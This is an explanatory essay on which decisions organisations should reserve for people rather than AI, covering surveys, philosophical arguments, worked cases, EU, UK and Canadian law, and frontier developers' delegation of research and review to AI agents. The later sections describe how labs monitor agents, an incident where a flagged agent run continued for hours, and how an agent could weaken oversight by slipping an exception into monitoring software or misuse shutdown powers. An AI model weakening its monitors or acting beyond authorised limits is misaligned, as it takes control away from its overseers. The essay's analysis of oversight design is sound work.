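Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults to measure how common each kind of objection is. Respondents rated a sample of 940 occupations, first for AI as it was at the time and then for AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Search Engine Journal reports that about 12% of occupations, including clergy and childcare workers, met strong moral resistance however good the AI was. Most resistance therefore seems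 to depend on AI's current limits. But respondents rated whole occupations, and someone who objects to AI replacing a priest might still let it keep the parish accounts.

A registered trial, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a stricter test. Participants state how much better in performance, equal treatment or cost an alternative system would have to be before they accepted it. The improvements offered go up to 100%, and anyone who rejects them all counts as a "never-switcher", though some of these people might accept a larger improvement.

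### Lists that mix the two

Lists of forbidden uses often combine objections of principle with objections to the unreliability of current AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that the AI developer Anthropic wanted to keep out of its American military contracts. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", but objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's systems are too unreliable. Better AI would weaken his main objection to the weapons but make the surveillance more dangerous.

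Huq also proposes two limits. Machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable for them to predict, as in a job with no good measure of performance, or where the decision calls for moral judgement. A better measure of performance might remove the first limit, but it would not affect the second. Arts Council England's ban on AI assessing grant applications could be either kind of limit. The ban may be out of date within a few years if the "human judgement" that staff wanted to protect means good judgement, but it may not be if the phrase means judgement by a human being.

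An organisation should record the reason for each ban. A temporary ban also needs a review date and a description of the evidence that would end it. Without these records, a manager who sees an impressive new product might drop a ban that staff meant to be permanent, or keep one that no longer has a purpose.

### Responsibility

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, somebody must be able to answer for it.
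2. Answering for a decision means giving the reasons for it and accepting blame if they were bad.
3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. Nobody else can do it for a decision they did not make.
5. A person must therefore make the decision.

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2020) argues that machines may produce descriptions but should leave evaluations to people. Calling a man's behaviour "loitering" describes it, calling it "suspicious" also implies that something is wrong with it, and calling it "bad" expresses only disapproval. A machine may report that the man is alone and loitering, but a person should decide whether that makes him suspicious. Similarly, an AI system could tell a council that a cleaner's income fell by a third in March, but not that she is in hardship.

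In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins (2025) gives four reasons for not delegating evaluation to machines. First, nobody can establish how well a machine evaluates. Second, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. Third, people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI cannot provide. Fourth, a machine that evaluates could change people's values.

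Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The point about contemporary AI may stop applying as AI improves, and current language models can already list considerations for their conclusions, though these may not be the ones that produced the answer. The point about measurement applies to hardship, on which experienced officers disagree, but not to every evaluative word. For example, a bank that labels a payment suspicious can check by asking the customer whether she made it.

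Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, warns that people who delegate moral judgements lose control over moral decision-making itself, as well as over individual cases. If an AI system decided for ten years who was in hardship, new officers might learn what hardship means from its decisions. A more accurate system would not prevent this, because the officers would have even less reason to question it.

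The fourth premise is the weakest. Ministers and newspaper editors regularly answer for decisions that other people made. The psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, asks what an AI system could decide that a human had not in some sense delegated to it. The public seems to think similarly. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments comparing how people judge human and machine actions, suggests that delegating to AI moves responsibility up the chain of command.

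The head of the grants team can therefore take the blame for a bad system. But the cleaner wants to know why she was refused, and "our system is usually right" doesn't explain that. The responsibility argument rules out delegation when nobody can give the actual reasons for an individual decision. A system that reliably recorded its reasons would largely answer this objection.

### Legitimacy

1. Some decisions bind people only because a particular person or body has the authority to make them.
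2. The holder may pass that authority on only as far as whoever granted it allows.
3. Nobody has allowed an AI system to exercise it.
4. AI may therefore not make the decision, however good its answer would be.

One argument is that some decisions are binding only when an authorised person makes them, so an AI system's better judgement would not be enough to justify delegating them. For example, a judge who is ill cannot send a more capable friend to court, because nobody would have to obey the friend's verdict, even though it might be better.

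In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for guidance in American administrative law, which governs how Congress gives power to agencies that know more about their subject than it does. Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Agencies have to consider the whole record of evidence, hear from people their rules would affect, and give their true reasons instead of inventing plausible ones afterwards. Courts can check whether an agency took these steps even when they can't judge whether its decision was right.

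Caputo applies these lessons to the use of AI in governing AI. For example, an AI system could research and propose the threshold at which a developer must comprehensively evaluate a system's risks. It would work under clear guidance, and an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the threshold. Caputo also suggests that some matters may be non-delegable, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. Even for these, Caputo's proposal allows AI to do the design work if people closely instruct and oversee it.

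The third premise of the legitimacy argument is the weakest, because whoever granted the authority can change its terms. A parliament can pass a law that lets software decide benefit claims, and a company's board can let software approve refunds. The argument therefore supports "never" in the sense that it applies however good the system becomes, but it stops applying once the delegation is authorised.

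The exception is the power to decide which decisions AI may make. If the council delegated that power, it would give AI the authority to limit delegation. Similarly, Congress may use agencies to help it do its work but may not hand over its power entirely.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and the comparison is imperfect because people can question and dismiss an agency's officials. However, Caputo thinks researchers may eventually understand an AI system's reasons better than anyone can understand an official's. It would then be easier to require true reasons from the system than from the official.

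### Respect

1. A person facing a grave decision deserves a hearing from someone who can understand what it means for their life.
2. An AI system cannot understand this, even if its answer is right.
3. A human decider can understand it, and will take the trouble to do so.
4. A human being must therefore make the decision.

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that somebody has to endorse a decision for the particular person it affects, knowing what it will do to them. The argument rests on "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. A judge who only reads out a sentence chosen by AI does not endorse it in this way. Susienka thinks the duty is especially strong for judges and doctors, whose roles already give them obligations to the person in front of them. On this view, a court that used AI for everyone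 would still fail to show people this respect, even though it treated them equally.

Susienka also objects that statistical systems judge "people like me" instead of the individual, though officers too generalise from people they have met before. This objection is closer to an argument for "not yet" than for "never". *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes assessing data-driven rules by individualisation, uncertainty and harm. A system that read the cleaner's whole letter and passed doubtful cases to an officer might do well on all three.

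Experiments cast some doubt on how much people care whether a judge understands them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that Americans rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. But beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain the gap better than doubts about whether the judge understood the person. A hearing made proceedings before AI judges seem fairer too.

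Susienka could reply that respect doesn't depend on what observers think, and later research supports this. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with 7,651 participants that giving a human the final say removed the fairness gap even when that person barely examined the AI's recommendation, although among Black liberals it removed only part of the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. If people are content with a judge who hardly looks at the case, their approval is poor evidence that anyone has respected the defendant.

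But a human presence doesn't always reassure people. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults about workplaces with different safety systems. Respondents expected AI monitoring to work as well as human supervisors but thought it less respectful of workers' dignity, and combining the two did not solve this problem. They may have been objecting to constant surveillance, which differs from a single grave decision.

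The third premise is the weakest, because an officer with two minutes for each file doesn't recognise the person it concerns. The argument therefore supports a human decision only if the organisation gives the decider enough time to listen. The affected person may also not want a human decision, and Susienka would let someone who has suffered biased treatment choose an AI judge. Respect is therefore a better argument for offering everyone a human decision than for imposing one.

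Huq, a leading critic of a general right to a human decision, prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that protects privacy, equality and due process. But Huq also excludes morally charged judgements from machine decision-making, and so partly agrees with those who argue that some decisions should never be delegated.

### Irreversibility

1. Nobody can undo certain decisions once they take effect.
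2. Appeals and refunds come too late to correct mistakes in these decisions.
3. Only a human decision is safe enough without such remedies.
4. A person must therefore make them.

The third premise fails as a general rule, because a hospital can't undo a doctor's fatal mistake either. Irreversibility makes mistakes more serious no matter who makes them, so it is a reason to give the decision to whoever makes fewer. It is also a reason to wait before acting and to get a second opinion. The danger particular to AI is that one faulty system may repeat an irreversible mistake many times before anyone notices. Limiting how many cases the system can decide in a day would reduce that danger.

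Refusing to use AI can also have irreversible effects. According to Huq, community pressure led the city of Flint, Michigan, in 2018 to replace a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes with human judgement, which found far fewer of them. Lead from old pipes can permanently harm a child's development. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to withhold a decision from an AI system only until the system makes fewer mistakes than people, after which it becomes a reason to delegate.

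### Loss of skill

1. An organisation must be able to take back any decision it delegates.
2. It therefore needs people who can make the decision and can tell when the system is making it badly.
3. People keep this ability only by continuing to make the decision.
4. The organisation must therefore never delegate the decision completely.

Better AI strengthens this argument, because people practise less when they trust the system more. Susienka adds that using AI gives organisations less reason to hire and train people for these roles.

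An organisation may also lose the habit of questioning its own rules. An officer who has to refuse the cleaner because of one busy month might tell a manager that the council averages income over the wrong period. If software applies the rule correctly every time, nobody may think to ask whether the council should keep following it. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's view that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it.

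The third premise is again the weakest. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and officers could similarly decide one application in ten without seeing the AI's answer. This would keep them in practice and show the council where they disagree with the system. If delegation saves £4 per case, as in the earlier example, the council would lose a tenth of its savings. Whether one in ten is enough would depend on the work, and Susienka's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of how quickly skills fade. The first premise is also too broad, because organisations don't need to preserve every skill. Few need clerks who can do long division, for example.

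### What it costs to refuse

The most common reply to all five arguments is that people are biased, tired and slow. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and that AI can diagnose illness better than many doctors. An organisation may also find it easier to correct a fault in an algorithm than a prejudice in its staff. Susienka answers, correctly, that an AI system is never neutral because people choose its data and its definition of success, but a biased system can still be fairer than the person it replaces.

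If AI does make fewer and less harmful mistakes, this reply defeats the "not yet" arguments. It doesn't refute the "never" arguments, but it does show that following them means accepting more harm from mistakes. The council might reasonably spend £10 on giving a refused applicant a proper conversation. Making everyone wait three months so that a person could make every decision would be harder to defend, because a long wait isn't respectful either.

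Another reply is that the human decision may be a formality. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises human oversight as a remedy on which governments have come to rely. Susienka largely agrees about the danger, and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's description of such overseers as "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. A token signature does not satisfy the arguments from responsibility and respect, so the reply is a good objection to token oversight, but not to a decision that a person actually makes.

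### Dismissing an employee

Suppose the council's software finds that a grants officer has repeatedly paid ineligible applicants. The software makes about as many mistakes as a manager and gives no reasons. If it could dismiss the officer, all five arguments would apply to some extent, though loss of skill would matter least because managers rarely dismiss people. The table changes one feature of this case at a time.

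| What changes | Which arguments survive |
|---|---|
| Tests prove the software more accurate than any manager | Responsibility, legitimacy, respect and loss of skill |
| It gives the true reasons for its decision | Legitimacy, respect, irreversibility and loss of skill |
| The board authorises it to dismiss staff | All except legitimacy |
| The officer asks for an AI decision because her manager dislikes her | All except respect |
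| The penalty is a note on her file that expires after a month | Responsibility and legitimacy, both weaker |

Tests can support the claim that software is "more accurate" at identifying who approved which payments, but not at identifying who deserves dismissal, because sensible managers disagree about that. An employee may have approved the payments because her manager told her to clear a backlog, and perhaps nobody recorded the instruction.

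Even if software had all the relevant facts and produced the right decision, dismissing an employee by automatic email would deny her a hearing from anyone who understood what the job meant to her. Respect for the employee is therefore the best argument for leaving dismissal decisions to people. Software can still collect the evidence, provided a manager hears her side before deciding.

### Choosing between two patients for one bed

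When an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it, a doctor normally decides which patient gets it. One patient may die as a result whether a doctor or an AI system decides, so the fact that a death can't be reversed is no reason to prefer the doctor.

Suppose tests show that a system is better than any doctor at predicting who will benefit most from the bed, and that it identifies the right patient in 90 of 100 cases while doctors do so in 80. If the doctors ignore it, the bed goes to the patient who would benefit less in ten more cases. Responsibility is a weak objection if the doctor can explain the prediction and the rule for using it. Respect still matters because both patients have a relationship with the doctor, but neither seems likely to accept a lower chance of survival for a more personal decision. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option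 despite the moral loss.

The argument from legitimacy still holds, but it applies to the rule more than to the individual choice. A prediction can't establish whether a younger patient should take priority over an older one who has a slightly better chance of a good outcome. A body with the authority to settle that question has to do so in advance. The argument from loss of skill also holds, because a doctor may have to choose alone if the system fails.

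If instead the two patients have exactly the same prospects, greater accuracy doesn't help. Many people would then consider it fair to draw lots, even though that requires no understanding of either patient. This is a problem for the respect argument, because it suggests that a grave decision doesn't always need a decider who understands the people involved. It seems to matter instead that people chose the lottery for good reasons and that someone explains it to the family. The legitimacy argument therefore still applies, as does the part of the respect argument about how the family hears the news.

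If no doctor can reach the unit in time, the arguments from responsibility and respect can't justify waiting, because both patients could die. For the decision to be legitimate, the hospital still needs to have approved an emergency rule beforehand. When a doctor is present, it is probably best for the doctor to follow the prediction in most cases, remain free to depart from it for a stated reason, and speak to both families.

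### Blocking a payment within a second

A bank's system detects an unusual card payment and has one second to block it. No person can decide that quickly, so the bank has to choose between an automated block and no block. If the payment is blocked, the customer can confirm it on her phone and try again a minute later.

None of the five arguments is strong here. The bank can answer for its policy, and the customer's contract can authorise it. Briefly holding a payment is not a very grave decision, and it is much easier to reverse than a payment to a thief. People could never judge payments in a second, so delegation doesn't erode that skill, though the bank still needs investigators who understand fraud.

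Robbins's argument might forbid the block, since calling a payment "suspicious" is an evaluation. The bank could have its system report only facts, such as a new device and an amount ten times larger than usual, and let staff decide in advance which combinations to block. But this might catch less fraud than a model that has learned subtler patterns. Robbins (2022) also words the limit differently in *What Machine’s Shouldn’t Do*, saying that machines should make only decisions that need no justifying explanation and whose efficacy someone could in principle prove. A one-minute block arguably meets both conditions, because its effects are slight and customers can usually say whether a payment was genuine.

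| What changes | Which arguments gain force or survive |
|---|---|
| Tests prove the system more accurate than any person | None, apart from a weak worry about investigators' skills |
| The bank can hold the payment for a day | Responsibility, because a person now has time to examine the case |
| The block freezes the whole account for a month | Responsibility, respect and irreversibility |
| The system also reports the customer to the police | Responsibility, legitimacy, respect and irreversibility |

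How long a block on an account lasts matters more than how accurate the system is. A customer who can't reach her money for a month may miss her rent and lose her home, and an accusation of fraud can damage her reputation even if the police drop the case. This may be why Friis and Riley found that people resist AI as a fraud examiner even where it is capable, since examiners investigate and accuse people. The bank could let AI block an account for up to an hour and require an investigator to speak to the customer before extending the block.

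## Decisions reserved for people by law and by company rule

Organisations must keep some decisions with people by law, even if they find none of the moral arguments for doing so convincing. Some laws require a person to make the decision, others require only that a person can step in, and a few forbid certain uses of AI altogether, even with a manager's approval.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit is significant enough, but showing them an irrelevant advertisement usually isn't. The right applies to decisions made by companies, charities and public bodies, whether they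 use AI or simpler software.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A bank can therefore sometimes let software refuse a loan and involve an employee only if the customer objects. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health.

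The main limit on Article 22 of the GDPR is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer makes the decision, the article doesn't apply, however bad the software's advice was. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection regulators tried to rule out token involvement by saying that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An officer who clicks "agree" on every refusal would not meet that standard, but one who studies an applicant's file for ten minutes and then follows the software's score probably would, even if the score was wrong.

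### When a score counts as the decision

Some organisations produce only a score and leave the decision to somebody else. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

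On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores almost every time. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, even though only SCHUFA had one. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains.

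The ruling matters to sellers of scores as well as buyers. A supplier can't avoid Article 22 by calling its score a recommendation if customers nearly always follow it. The Polish job centres may be a public-service example, since clerks there almost always accepted the score.

The court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. A lender that turns down 95% of people with low scores is probably drawing strongly on the score, but one that treats it as one of five factors and lends to a third of low scorers may not be. A lender can't tell how strongly it draws on the score unless it records how often its staff depart from it.

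The case also concerned two separate organisations. If a council calculates its own scores and its officers decide, the same body holds the explanation and makes the decision, so the question is whether the officers are really involved.

### Britain's looser rule and the EU's proposed change

In Britain, Parliament replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the person about the decision and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data.

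The cleaner's letter mentions that her son needs a special diet, which is probably information about his health. The council may therefore face stricter rules if its software reads the letter than if it reads only her bank statements, even though ignoring the letter would make the decision worse.

The EU is considering a smaller change in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. At present, a bank's customer can argue that an automated decision isn't necessary for a contract because the bank has staff who could make it. Under the proposal, according to the law firm bpv Grigorescu, the decision could count as necessary even if it was technically possible to make it another way. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moves Article 22 away from being a prohibition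 with limited exceptions.

Article 22 stays as it is until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt a change. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a first Council compromise that dropped several of the proposed GDPR amendments. Governments were discussing another version on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. EU leaders wanted agreement on all the pending packages before the end of 2026, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026).

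### Closing a platform worker's account

EU law is much stricter about couriers and drivers who find work through an app. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, and it protects self-employed workers as well as employees. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exception for consent or contracts.

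The platform must also give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Few other laws protect both the worker and the staff who review the decision.

The directive still lets software make many decisions, including setting a courier's pay and choosing who gets each job. If the software cuts the jobs it offers a courier from thirty a week to two, the account stays open but the courier loses most of the income. The courier could argue that this does harm equivalent to closing the account, and courts will have to decide. The directive also doesn't protect warehouse employees whose managers use similar software, unless those employees work for a platform.

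The EU's Platform Work Directive takes effect through national laws, which governments had to pass by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

### What the EU AI Act asks of people

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers organisations that supply or use AI systems in the EU. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Except for medical or safety reasons, an employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions, even if a manager confirms the result. Some of the other bans come closer to reserving a decision for people. Police may not use AI to predict, from a profile or personality traits alone, that someone will commit a crime, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. Where police may use live facial recognition at all, they can't base a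 decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output.

The Act treats many other uses as high-risk, including AI that screens job applicants, rates people's credit or assesses claims for essential public benefits. Developers have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

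The Act doesn't require a person to make every high-risk decision. If the cleaner lived in Dublin, her council could comply with these duties while letting software refuse her, provided a competent officer monitored the system and could reverse the refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR would be the bigger obstacle to the automated refusal. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

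A system that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting letters by date, isn't high-risk unless it profiles people. Software that scores the cleaner's need would still be high-risk. The credit category excludes the detection of financial fraud, so these oversight duties wouldn't normally cover a bank's one-second block on a card payment.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them, which the law firm Steptoe describes as the proposal's most significant change to the Act. The proposed final dates were 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expected the amendments to enter into force on 1 August 2026. An organisation should confirm the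 final text in the EU's Official Journal before relying on the later dates, because the original deadline would still apply if the amendments were not in force.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the required level of human involvement on how much harm a decision could do. It is a government policy rather than an act of parliament, and it binds federal departments but not provinces, city councils or companies. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so it still applies when a department describes a system's score as advice.

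Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire that produces an impact score. Level I covers decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and level IV covers those with very serious and irreversible effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

This approach lets a department automate small decisions without arguing about what "solely" means. Its weakness is that the department scores itself, although it has to publish the result. Safeguards can also lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, its impact score falls by 15%. A system that starts at 58% would then drop from level III to level II, because the boundary is about 50%, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision.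 That is sensible if the safeguards prevent harm, but consulting experts beforehand doesn't reduce the amount of money someone loses when they are wrongly refused a pension.

The table compares similar decisions under these rules.

| Decision | Must a person make it? |
|---|---|
| A Spanish bank refuses a loan | Not if a GDPR exception applies, though the customer can usually demand human intervention |
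| A delivery platform closes a courier's account in Spain | Yes, once national law puts the directive into effect |
| A Spanish supermarket dismisses an employed driver | Usually, because a GDPR exception would be hard to justify |
| A British council refuses a hardship grant | Often not, if it offers the required safeguards |
| A Canadian federal department refuses a benefit | Only at impact levels III and IV |

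### What AI developers delegate

Most of these laws protect a particular person from a particular decision. They hardly apply to an AI company that lets its own agents help build the next model, because no applicant or employee is the subject of the decision. These companies probably delegate more of their core work to AI than any other organisations do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this is speeding up its work.

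*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), divides this delegation into three parts. Execution is the work itself, such as writing research code or preparing training data. Review means checking what agents produce and watching for harmful behaviour. Decision-making includes choosing what to research and authorising steps that would be damaging or hard to reverse if they were wrong.

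Organisations have gone furthest in delegating execution to AI. By November 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 90% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 working days of agent effort for each working day of human labour. Both figures measure the amount of work, not the progress it produced.

Agents also do most of the reviewing. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them. The software flags one or two records in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 million and 100 million, and people read at most about one record in a million. Software selects those 50 as the most worrying, so they are not a random sample. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story,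 adds that software screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. The company's safety depends heavily on how good this software is.

### What "leads 26%" means

The best-known figure is that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues give the starting point as under 1% in February, while KSL gives it as 1% in March. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this measure and two others, which cover how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

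The figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it, correct it and approve the output. That is close to the third degree of delegation, where AI acts after approval. AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

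Pistillo and colleagues take the growth to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions to release models, but the 26% doesn't show that. An agent can lead the work of cleaning a data set without helping decide whether the finished model is released. Their report later describes decision-making as the least advanced part, with people still setting the broad direction and making the main go/no-go decisions.

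One Anthropic project suggests this could change. Agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for a person was setting the direction. Choosing experiments is a smaller decision than releasing a model, but it can shape the options a manager eventually sees.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. If this go/no-go decision had been left to an AI agent tasked with producing the best model as soon as possible, the agent might have had little reason to wait.

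### A public list of reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues propose that developers disclose which consequential decisions they will not delegate to AI. Their examples include:

- approving a costly pre-training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model, whether inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- using a particular version of a model as the basis for further development
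- shutting down agents or training runs

Companies would also explain how they make sure approvers form their own judgement, and would report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision. A US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would set the standard. Companies could publish the information or give it to officials in confidence.

The main argument for the list is that nobody outside a company can object to a change they don't know about. At present a developer could let an agent approve internal deployments without telling anyone, and the public would bear part of the risk. With a list, removing an item would be visible, and somebody would have to justify it. The list would also help staff. An engineer who saw an agent start a large training run would know that it had broken a rule, rather than wonder whether a manager had quietly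 allowed it.

If only people may stop an agent, a dangerous one keeps working while they decide. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. It would usually be safer to let software pause any run and reserve the decision to restart it for people. Permanent shutdowns are different, because a faulty or hostile agent could use them to end safety research.

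### Competition

The strongest pressure against such a list is speed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As companies automate more of the process, the remaining human steps hold it back more. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

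This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. Suppose agents work 100 times faster than people. If they do half the work, the process runs about twice as fast. At 90% it runs about 9 times as fast, at 95% about 17 times and at 99% about 50 times. Automating the last few human steps therefore speeds up the process much more than automating the first few, and a company that keeps people in those last steps may fall behind one that doesn't.

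Delay is a serious objection to reserving frequent decisions for people, such as whether to scale up each promising experiment, but a weaker objection to reserving rare ones. If a training run takes 90 days and people need three days to approve it, the approval adds about 3% to the total time. If a company can't wait three days before its largest investment of the year, an AI approver wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Companies would also lose less by waiting if a common standard made their competitors wait too.

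### Vague wording

A list could also be so vague that it rules out very little. "Large training run" needs a threshold in money or computing power, or an agent could start ten medium-sized runs without approval. "Internal deployment" might mean first making a model available to staff, or every later extension of what it may do. Weakening oversight is even harder to define, because an agent might do it by adding one harmless-looking exception to the monitoring software.

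Pistillo and colleagues suggest a shared classification of consequential decisions, and note that Epoch AI's list of research tasks doesn't include relaxing the monitoring of agents. They don't specify thresholds. A fixed threshold could become outdated, because better methods may let a smaller training run produce a more dangerous model. Companies would have to revise the threshold regularly, and could loosen it each time.

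The word "approve" also needs a definition, because under most wordings of the rule a manager could comply by signing whatever an agent recommends. Developers could borrow the test that European regulators use for "solely" in the GDPR.

### Promises that outsiders can't check

Even a precise list is of limited use if nobody can check whether the company follows it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult such checks are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR and Anthropic had planned to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but dropped this from the assessment halfway through.

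METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust. Reserved decisions should also be easier to check than the pace of research, because a company makes few of them and each should leave a record of who approved what and when. An auditor could compare that record with the computing logs to find large runs that nobody authorised. This would reveal an agent that acted without permission, but it wouldn't show whether a manager had read what they signed.

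Apollo Research also has an interest here, since it recommends independent examination and has tested monitoring software for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its recommendation may still be right, because companies have an obvious interest in assessing their own work.

### What companies have promised so far

Developers have made several safety commitments in recent months, but most don't address which decisions should be reserved for people. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that included independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the pact names no auditors and isn't legally binding.

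Anthropic has said it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. If it does, they could check a list of decisions reserved for people, provided such a list exists.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Such a limit would determine when a company has to stop, but not whether a person or an AI system judges that it is safe to continue.

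People such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees still make the main decisions at these companies, but the companies could change that. Deutsche Telekom's rule that only people may draw conclusions with legal effects on its staff is a firmer commitment, because management agreed it with a works council that can object if the rule is broken.

Anthropic has come closest to announcing something similar. In the November 2026 version of its filing to sell shares to the public, it told investors it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI takes on more of its research. Pistillo and colleagues note that the company has not yet said which decisions.

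## Finding out who might be excluded

People can be excluded from the decision about AI, from the service it provides, or from its benefits. For example, a council's rule that only a person may refuse a hardship grant protects only applicants whose forms reach that person. It doesn't help a cleaner if the online form rejects her payslips first. Organisations rarely intend to exclude people, and they rarely hear about it because people who give up on a form don't usually write in to explain why.

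### The decision, the service and the benefits

An organisation excludes people when it decides how to use AI without hearing from them. Suppose the council holds a workshop for its grants officers and ten people who recently received a grant. All ten managed to complete the application form. Nobody invites the people who couldn't, because they aren't on the council's list of recipients.

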